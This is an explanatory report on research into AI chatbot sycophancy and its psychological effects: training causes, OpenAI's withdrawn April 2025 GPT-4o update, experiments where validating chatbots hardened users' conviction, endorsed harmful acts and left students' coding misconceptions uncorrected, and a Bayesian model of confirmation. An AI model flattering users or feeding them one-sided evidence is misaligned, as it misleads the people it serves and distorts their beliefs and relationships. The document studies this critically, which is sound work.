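# Psychological effects of AI chatbots on mental health and belief formation: what the evidence so far shows

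## What are the psychological effects of chatbots, and how are they studied?

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The most widely used ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general assistants built on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI use the same technology, but their makers market them as friends, partners or characters. The psychological effects of chatbots are the changes that talking to them causes in what people believe, how they think and feel, and whom they turn to. Research on these effects is young because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and the products keep changing while researchers study them.

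### How developers build a chatbot, and why it tends to agree

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting "base model" can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example prompts paired with good answers. They then train it to give answers that people prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes much the same sequence for ChatGPT, with rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

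That last ingredient is the usual explanation for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. If raters favour answers that take their side, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developer makes training favour high rewards. If a user states a false belief, the base model might endorse it in 40% of its answers and correct it in the rest. If endorsements earn one point more than corrections and β is 1, the share of endorsements rises to 64%. If corrections earn the extra point, it falls to about 20%. Training therefore amplifies whichever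 kind of answer the reward favours, but it adds few endorsements when the base model almost never endorses the falsehood.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Its training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the clicks had probably amplified the problem, in combination with other changes that had each looked beneficial. Some expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company released it.

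But human approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small models, using copies the developers had published from every stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Much of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which models learn from example answers. On a test of social sycophancy, which counts behaviors such as validating the user's feelings and accepting the user's framing, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after this stage. The developers' choice of example answers may therefore matter as much as what users reward.

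*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile some of the conflicting results. The study tested 13 versions of open models and found two separate behaviours. The first, deferring to a claim placed in the question, appeared in every base model, and was stronger when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The second, dropping a correct answer because the user objects, was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with later training. Both studies tested small open models, not ChatGPT, so they do not contradict OpenAI's account of its own failure, but they make it unlikely that removing one reward signal would remove sycophancy.

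Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has estimated how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. In spring 2026 it sampled a million conversations and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people sought personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to an excerpt from the company's report in Willison (2026). Anthropic reports that a newer model halved the rate in relationship guidance. The company was assessing its own product with its own classifier, which is not ideal, but the differences between topics are still informative because the rate was highest where answers are hard to check.

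### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them every day, and 4% described their use as almost constant.

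Emotional use is much less common, and estimates of it vary widely. In the same survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, while 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). Yet the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University estimated that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of a sample of 2,028 adults in Britain had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

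Most of the gap between 10% and 33% probably comes from differences in the survey questions. Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* includes entertainment and relationship advice in its category, while the British question counts anyone who did any of three things even once in a year. Regular use was far lower in the British sample, at 8% weekly and 4% daily. Surveys of American teenagers diverge even more. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which 13% used generative AI for emotional support and another in which 52% regularly used AI for companionship.

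Chat records give a third view, because they count conversations instead of people. In about 6% of the Claude conversations that Anthropic reviewed, users sought personal advice, most often on health, careers, relationships or money, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Most emotional use does not involve companion products. Of the British adults who had turned to AI for company or support, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, so research confined to companion apps would miss most of them.

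### Which effects are in question

Chatbots could affect at least six psychological outcomes, improving one while worsening another. Public debate tends to combine these into a single question of whether chatbots are good or bad for people's minds, but people's answers vary with the outcome. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults. They found that 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 29% thought so for stress. About three in ten were unsure in each case. These opinions are not evidence of effects, but the respondents were right to answer differently for loneliness and stress.

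Two of these effects concern thinking. The first is on beliefs. A conversation can change what a person believes, or change only how confident they are in a belief they already hold. The second is on independent thinking, meaning whether people still work things out and check them. Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for relying on another source for what one believes. Everyone depends on doctors and encyclopaedias in this way. The dependence does harm when the source does not deserve the trust, or when relying on it erodes the ability to check. A student with a good chatbot might hold more true beliefs than before but be less able to tell when one is false.

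Loneliness and attachment are also different effects. Loneliness is the distress of having less company or closeness than one wants, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Attachment is a bond with the chatbot itself. Kirk and colleagues measured it by how sad people felt when their conversations ended, and by whether they felt understood, relied on the chatbot between sessions and were comfortable disclosing personal things to it. They also distinguished liking a chatbot from wanting to return to it, since in gambling and drug use people may keep wanting something that they enjoy less and less. Emotional dependence is an extreme form of attachment in which a person needs the chatbot for comfort and suffers when it is unavailable, and it might develop even while the person feels less lonely.

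The remaining two outcomes are medical. The first is symptoms of depression or anxiety, which most people have to some degree. Standard questionnaires measure these well enough for researchers to compare group averages. The second is crises, such as suicide attempts and psychotic episodes. This category also includes delusions (false beliefs that a person holds despite clear evidence against them) and what the press calls "AI psychosis", in which psychotic symptoms arise or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. Crises affect few people, so a group's average can improve even while some of its members have one.

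### How to read the result of a trial

Most of the numbers in this field come from comparisons between groups. Suppose researchers want to know whether using a chatbot for four weeks reduces loneliness, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. They recruit 400 people and use a computer to randomly assign 200 to the chatbot and 200 to writing a journal. This is called randomisation. People who choose to use chatbots differ from those who do not in age, mood and many other ways. Randomisation spreads these differences roughly evenly between the two groups, including differences the researchers haven't thought of.

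Both groups average 55 at the start. Four weeks later, the chatbot group has improved by nine points, to 46, and the control group, who wrote in journals, has improved by five, to 50. The chatbot group would probably have improved by five points anyway, because a bad month passed or because it was comforting to have something to do each evening, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is the remaining four points. The journal writers are called an "active" control because they did something comparable instead of nothing. If the researchers had compared the chatbot with a waiting list, the effect might well have looked larger.

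Whether four points is a large difference depends on how much people's scores vary to begin with. If the standard deviation, the usual spread of scores, is 20 points, the effect size is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2. Researchers write this as d = 0.2 or 0.2 SD, and by convention call it small. This means the average chatbot user ends up less lonely than about 58% of the journal writers, where 50% would mean no difference. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers roughly compare studies that used different questionnaires, although it doesn't make different outcomes equivalent.

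A different group of 400 people would have produced a slightly different number, so researchers report a confidence interval. Here the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 7.9 points to a reduction of 0.1, which barely excludes zero. If the study's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in 95% of studies. With only 50 people in each group, the interval for the same four-point difference would run from a reduction of 11.8 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers could not then say whether the chatbot had helped or harmed, so a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one.

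Researchers may also be tempted to search through many outcomes for an effect. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, about one would still be expected to cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data, so that readers can distinguish predicted results from chance findings.

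### Four kinds of evidence

In a short experiment, participants talk to a chatbot for a few minutes to an hour. Researchers randomly assign them to different versions, perhaps one that agrees with them and one that stays neutral, and measure the outcome straight away. This is the clearest way to show that a particular feature causes an immediate change. But participants may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly (a demand effect), and researchers may learn little from a short laboratory session about the effects of daily use over a year.

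A longitudinal randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance and follows them over time. In one preregistered trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each participant to one. They also randomly varied whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier chats. Another 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and answered questions a month later. Comparing the five versions isolates the effect of warmth, and the single-session group helps to separate the effects of one conversation from those of a month of conversations. Neither comparison shows what happens to people who never use a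 chatbot. Trials of this length also lose participants (11% of the daily group did not finish), which can distort the results if the people who leave are those who fared badly. Conversations on a researcher's schedule also differ from those that people seek out themselves, such as when they are alone at night.

Surveys that follow the same people over months or years capture that second kind of use. Researchers ask about chatbot use and loneliness in, for example, January and again in June, then check whether use in January goes with a change in loneliness by June. Unlike a single survey, this shows which came first, but it doesn't establish the cause. People may turn to a chatbot because they feel loneliness coming on, or a divorce may lead to both. Comparing each person with themselves at other times removes the influence of stable traits such as temperament, but not of events such as a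 divorce.

Clinical cases and chat logs are the main evidence on crises, mostly because trials are too small to capture rare events. An event that affected one user in 100,000 would affect 12,000 of OpenAI's weekly users, but a trial with 2,000 participants would most likely include none of them. Case material ranges from a report on one patient to a search through thousands of psychiatric notes. Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, some of them through a support group. They used a language model to label 391,562 messages with a set of 28 codes for what the user or the chatbot was doing, and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. Chat logs can show in detail what the chatbot wrote and how an exchange developed, which questionnaires cannot. Researchers cannot use these logs to estimate how common such exchanges are, because people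 entered the sample by reporting harm. They also cannot establish that the chatbot caused the harm, because the logs include no comparison group of similar people who did not use one.

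## Do chatbots that agree with users make them surer of their views?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from short experiments in which researchers vary how readily a chatbot agrees with people, then measure how sure of themselves those people are. The results appear to conflict, largely because the research teams compared the agreeable chatbot with different things. In several experiments, a few minutes with an agreeable chatbot left people surer that they were right. In a large experiment on decisions, an agreeable chatbot instead drew people with opposite inclinations closer together.

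### How often chatbots take the user's side

People on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole describe something they did and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. One person had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for looking for a bin, while a popular human reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home.

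In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts from this forum, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models 3,027 everyday requests for advice and 6,560 statements describing deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful acts. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

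Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The human rate on the forum posts was 0%, so no ratio can be calculated for them, and the figures for the three sets (48, 51 and 47) average about 49. Humans affirmed the user 39% of the time on everyday advice, so a 48-point difference would put the models at about 87%.

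These rates cover only the answers that clearly took a side. A typical model did so for about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so most replies neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The 49% figure shows that when the models took a side, they took the user's far more often than people did, but it does not describe the average chatbot answer.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

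Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a single reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

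People who got the endorsement rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined dilemmas and by 1.04 points in the live chats about real conflicts. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the dilemmas and by 0.49 points in the live chats. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those in the endorsement groups apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. The smaller effects in the live chats are probably the better guide to ordinary use, since people know far more about their own conflicts than about a dilemma they have just read.

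A warm, human-sounding reply swayed people no more than a neutral, machine-like one. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement swayed them just as much.

All of these figures are differences between a chatbot that endorsed the user's actions and one that disapproved of them. There was no group with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot. In the live chats, the average rating of being in the right was roughly 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after endorsement. The whole difference would be due to endorsement if people who had talked to nobody would also have averaged 4.2, and to disapproval if they would have averaged 5.2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

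The right comparison depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot. If they would have asked a frank friend, it is fair to compare the agreeable chatbot with a critical adviser, and by using the chatbot they miss a useful correction. These experiments do not show whether the chatbot made things worse for someone who would otherwise have brooded alone.

### Chatbots with and without instructions to flatter

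*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people in all. In the first, the researchers assigned 1,083 Americans to a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to validate their views on gun control, another was instructed to question those views, and a third had no instructions. The fourth group, a control, chatted with the model about owning dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

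According to Iyer's (2025) summary, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These shifts are small, but they followed one brief conversation on subjects most people had made up their minds about long before. The validating chatbot also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

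The ordinary GPT-4o, however, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers. Developers can clearly build a chatbot that hardens opinions, and a user could probably get one by asking for it, but the version most people use may not have the same effect.

### What agreement does to people who are mistaken

It is easier to tell who is right about faulty computer code than about politics or quarrels. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 undergraduates two broken machine-learning programs to repair, each with the help of a different chatbot. A hidden model first identified the student's misconceptions from their messages and passed the list to the chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to validate the student's beliefs, while the other had no such instructions and tended to correct them.

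Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots questions based on misconceptions at similar rates and relied on both about equally, but they followed unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one. One student, who said afterwards "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", spent several turns trying to run irrelevant code provided in support of a wrong idea.

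Before and after each task, the students also rated 12 statements about the program from -100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the sycophantic chatbot left them roughly unchanged. This fits a failure to correct existing misconceptions, which is milder than Bo and colleagues' claim that the sycophantic chatbot reinforced them. The number of statements students got right did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, only how confident they were in the right direction.

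The sample was small, and the corrective chatbot was given a list of the student's errors, which an ordinary chatbot would not have. The result also depends on how people ask for help. In pilot tests, students who simply asked what was wrong with the code got similar help from both chatbots, so the researchers had participants write down their own hypotheses first. The UK's AI Security Institute has found the same pattern in models generally. They agree more when the user sounds committed, and less when the user asks a question instead of stating a belief.

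### When the alternative is no chatbot at all

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared chatbot users with people who had no conversation. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom completed 10 of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill, forecasting share prices and contributing to a common fund. The two economists took the tasks from another team's earlier work, so they could not pick ones that suited a hypothesis.

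In one task, the participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent doubles, but there is a 10% chance that it gets lost. The participant first says whether they lean towards sending little or a substantial amount. A computer then randomly assigns them to decide straight away, to talk with a standard chatbot for about three minutes, or to talk with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. If agreement pushes people further the way they already lean, the gap between what generous and cautious participants send will widen.

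The standard chatbot favoured the user, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it. Across all 30 tasks, their choices were 1.03 SD apart when they had no chatbot. After talking to the standard chatbot, those leaning towards a high answer chose 0.113 SD lower and those leaning towards a low one chose 0.103 SD higher, which narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, although only 10 of these were even marginally significant individually. One task, on how much to pay for coffee, went marginally the other way.

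With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared. The gap in views was 0.03 SD narrower than with no chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the effect of the advice but did not push people further apart.

After talking to the standard chatbot, people were more confident that they had made the best decision, both on questions with a correct answer and on matters of preference. But their decisions were, on average, closer to what the other side had chosen, and the conversations did not make them detectably surer that the right answer lay on the side they had first leaned towards. In the political experiments, by contrast, greater confidence went together with a more extreme position.

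Few specialists expected the chatbot to narrow the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann described the design to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that the gap would widen. Only 10% predicted a narrowing as large as the real one. That narrowing was 0.13 SD in this comparison because the economists measured three yes-or-no tasks differently. The survey had just asked about sycophancy, which may have led the researchers to give that danger more weight.

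### Why the experiments disagree

Sorting the results on attitudes, judgements and decisions by what the researchers compared removes a good part of the conflict.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic version | A chatbot that disapproves | Cheng and colleagues | Conviction of being right 1.0 to 2.0 points higher on a 7-point scale |
| Sycophantic version | A chat about pets | Rathje and colleagues | Attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme, certainty 4.0 points higher |
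| Sycophantic version | No chat | Conlon and Schwardmann | No detectable change in the gap between opposite leanings |
| Standard version | A chat about pets | Rathje and colleagues | No significant increase in extremity |
| Standard version | No chat | Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap 0.22 SD narrower |

The studies used different scales, so effect sizes can't be compared across rows. Two teams compared a standard chatbot with an unrelated chat or no chat, and neither found that it made people more extreme. Effects of sycophancy appear when developers or researchers make a chatbot more sycophantic, or when it is compared with a critical one.

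The results also depend on the choice of cases. For the imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues picked posts in which GPT-4o had sided with someone whom the forum condemned. They tested the effect of a chatbot backing the wrong person, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann measured an average over tasks in which the chatbot's advice was often sound. Both results can be true, and the bad cases are not unusual. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, and Anthropic's review of Claude, described earlier, found sycophancy in a quarter of conversations about relationships.

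Different comparison conditions don't fully explain the mixed results, however. A chatbot instructed to agree with users made political attitudes more extreme than a chat about pets did, but it did not push economic decisions apart. One possible reason is that chatbots provide information as well as approval. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, the standard chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also converged more in conversations where it stated more facts. That link is only a correlation, but Rathje and colleagues found support for it in an experiment with 1,183 people. Chatbots that argued with one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while those that only validated or only disagreed had indistinguishable effects on extremity. The selection of facts therefore seems to matter more than flattery, and a chatbot that includes some facts from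 the other side could moderate users' views even while praising them.

If people gave every argument equal weight, a balance of 62 to 38 in favour of their leaning should push them further along it, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that opposing arguments carried more weight. To explain why ordinary sycophancy still did little harm, they suggest that people discount the flattery. Suppose a chatbot's honest advice would be to send the stranger $1.00, but it shifts this by 30 cents towards whatever the user prefers. A generous user is advised to send $1.30 and a cautious one $0.70. If both know about the shift, they correct for it and settle on $1.00. If a developer then raises the shift to 60 cents without their knowledge, the advice becomes $1.60 and $0.40, but they still correct by only 30 cents and settle on $1.30 and $0.70. This would also explain why adding extra sycophancy had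 a visible effect.

Some evidence suggests that people discount a chatbot's agreement. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, and in the debugging experiment, sycophancy did less damage to heavy users' beliefs. But heavy users may simply be better at getting information out of a chatbot. Other evidence suggests that people often don't recognize flattery. Participants in the political experiments considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. In the debugging experiment, 17 of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy, and several attributed the difference between the chatbots to how they had phrased their questions. Cheng and colleagues found that people who thought their adviser objective were swayed more. Perhaps people discount praise out of habit, as they do a shop assistant's, without forming any view about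 bias. Even conscious discounting may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal model in which a user who knows about the sycophancy can still end up badly wrong.

The kind of question may be another reason for the difference, although convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's data did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. However, even their moral tasks mostly involve small sums or hypothetical policies. Participants who have never considered how much of $3 to send to a stranger have little invested in the answer and may find even obvious arguments new, unlike someone who has spent a week going over a row with their sister. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity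 is at stake. It may also do more harm where people must look for evidence against their own idea, as in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), which asked 557 people to discover a hidden number rule.

None of these teams has run the experiment that would settle much of this. Researchers would give some people with real quarrels a standard chatbot, others a critical one, and others no chatbot.

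### Do people prefer chatbots that agree with them?

The findings conflict here too, mostly because the studies made different comparisons. In the experiments on quarrels, people rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones, and said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. They also had more trust in the endorsing chatbot's competence and integrity. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people consistently chose validating chatbots over disagreeable ones. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the change in attitudes came from the one-sided facts.

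Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, compared a standard chatbot with a more sycophantic one and found that people slightly preferred the standard one. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last was only marginally significant, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people want ever more flattery.

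Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and politely hold its ground unless the user offered new evidence. A default version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. On a test in which a simulated user keeps pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the default 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

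The researchers then had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, single-use plastics and the moderation of social media with one of the four versions. People rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, after statistical adjustment, it scored 0.78 points below the default for respect, 0.64 below it for satisfaction and 0.52 below it for trust. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. People seem to rate a chatbot lower if it contradicts them more than the default does, but no higher if it flatters them more, perhaps because the default already agrees with them about as much as they want.

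The lower marks did not reflect worse results. Another 198 people wrote two complaint emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. People using the objective version added more words than those using the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably among the four. In the discussions, people changed their opinions in 36 to 39% of conversations with each version. The clearest sign of an effect on certainty was that people lost confidence in 14% of their discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the default. Average confidence rose by similar amounts with all four versions. There was no group that did not chat, so it is unclear whether the chatbot caused that rise or whether people grow more confident simply by putting their opinions into words.

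Naveed and Fain cannot say whether people disliked the disagreement or its tone, because their instructions changed both. The debugging experiment gives some reason to suspect the tone. Its corrective chatbot encouraged students before pointing out a mistake, and they found it as helpful, reliable and enjoyable as the sycophantic one. But with 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

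Cheng and colleagues worry that these preferences create a feedback loop, in which people reward agreeable chatbots with good ratings and repeat visits, and developers then make them more agreeable still. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows that this can happen, but it does not seem to be the general trend. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading products of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance has not grown since 2024, and all were less sycophantic than the version instructed to boost confidence. The test covered only first replies about economic decisions, and the trend may be different for relationship advice. People's tastes may also change when they use a chatbot for longer than an hour in an experiment. Ibrahim, Hafner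 and colleagues examine this possibility in a three-week study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*.

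## How can agreement alone lead a careful reasoner to a false belief?

People in the experiments on quarrels and politics may have grown surer of themselves through bad reasoning, perhaps because they enjoyed the praise or skipped over what they did not want to hear. Two groups of researchers have considered an imaginary user without these weaknesses, who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Both found that this user can still become confident of something false, because the chatbot chooses which evidence the user sees.

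### Bayes' rule and its hidden assumption

A reasoner can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change a belief when new evidence arrives. One of the tasks Conlon and Schwardmann gave their participants illustrates the rule. A red bag contains 60% red marbles and 40% blue ones, and a blue bag contains the reverse. Somebody picks one of the bags, draws a red marble and holds it up. How likely is it that they picked the red bag?

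The rule is easiest to apply with odds. A red marble is 1.5 times as likely to come from the red bag as from the blue one (60% against 40%), so the reasoner multiplies the old odds on the red bag by 1.5. If the two bags were equally likely at the start, the odds go from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. In the actual task, the blue bag was twice as likely to be picked, so the odds go from 1:2 to 1.5:2. This raises the probability of the red bag from 33% to 43%, but the blue bag is still more likely.

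All this assumes that the person drew the marble blindly. If they looked into the bag and picked a red marble because the guesser had just said "red", the marble is no evidence of which bag it came from, since both bags contain red ones. A guesser who doesn't know they looked will still multiply by 1.5, which is correct arithmetic based on the false assumption that the draw was blind.

### Why the average belief stays put while each person grows surer

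Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* applies this idea to chatbots. A user has seen a little evidence that fits several explanations. They pick one, with a better chance of picking a likelier one, and tell the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore their choice and give examples drawn from the real world. With enough examples, the user would settle on the true explanation, or the closest to it among those they were considering. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives examples that would be expected if the user's explanation were true, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence.

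Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that the bag is red. Sixty of them tell the chatbot "red" and forty tell it "blue". The chatbot draws a marble from a red bag for each person in the first group, so 36 see red and 24 see blue. It draws from a blue bag for each person in the second group, so 16 see red and 24 see blue. Altogether, 52 see a red marble and raise their belief in the red bag to 69%, while 48 see a blue one and lower theirs to 50%, so the average belief is still exactly 60%.

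This calculation doesn't use the colour of the real bag, so the average can't move towards the truth. It doesn't move away either, because people name each colour in proportion to how strongly they believe in it. Red and blue marbles therefore turn up exactly as often as people already expected, and evidence that matches expectations doesn't change the average.

If everyone sticks to their first answer for 50 marbles, someone who said "red" will typically see 30 red marbles and 20 blue ones. Each of the ten extra red marbles multiplies their odds on the red bag by 1.5, which raises the odds by a factor of about 58 and leaves them 99% sure of the red bag. Someone who said "blue" ends up about 97% sure of the blue one. Although none of them has learned anything about the bag, sixty people are now nearly certain it is the red one and forty are nearly certain it is the blue one, so the average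 belief in red is still about 60%.

### A test with number triples

To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. In Wason's version, players learn that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule, then propose other triples and hear whether each one fits. Most people guess something like "increasing by 2" and try 6-8-10, which fits, as does every similar triple they try. The actual rule is "increasing numbers", so these tests can never expose the mistake.

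Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called this habit of examining cases where one expects the answer to be yes the positive test strategy. They defended it as a good general method that fails in particular circumstances, above all when every case that fits the guess also fits the true rule. The strategy can reveal an error when some cases fit the guess but not the rule. If the rule were "three even numbers", a player who believed it was "increasing by 2" might try 1-3-5, hear that it does not fit and discover the mistake.

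Batista and Griffiths used the rule "three even numbers", but their players could not test triples of their own, such as 1-3-5. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the triples, and all of them obeyed the rule. A player who guessed "increasing by 2" could therefore learn that the guess was wrong only by seeing a triple such as 2-8-14, which fits the rule but not the guess. After 2-4-6 and after each of two further triples, players stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The researchers divided 557 people among five versions of the chatbot, four of which appear here.

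| How the chatbot chose its triples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (standard chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To break the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

Players with the standard chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. Players given random triples found the rule five times as often as those with the standard chatbot. With the fifth version, which praised players warmly but had no instructions about triples, 11.8% found it. Praise evidently did not cause the poor results here. Rathje and colleagues found something similar for political opinions, where one-sided facts mattered more than validation. The standard chatbot's responses may not have been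 a form of flattery. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may interpret a stated guess as a request to check that guess, and so offer examples that match it.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than the fivefold gap suggests. Batista and Griffiths registered a prediction that players would find the rule less often with confirming triples than with disconfirming ones, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). They did not register a prediction comparing the standard chatbot with random triples. That comparison is the closest to the theory, though, because the theory contrasts a tailored sample with an impartial one, and triples chosen to disconfirm a guess are also tailored. The effect on confidence was much clearer. Even among players who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming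 ones.

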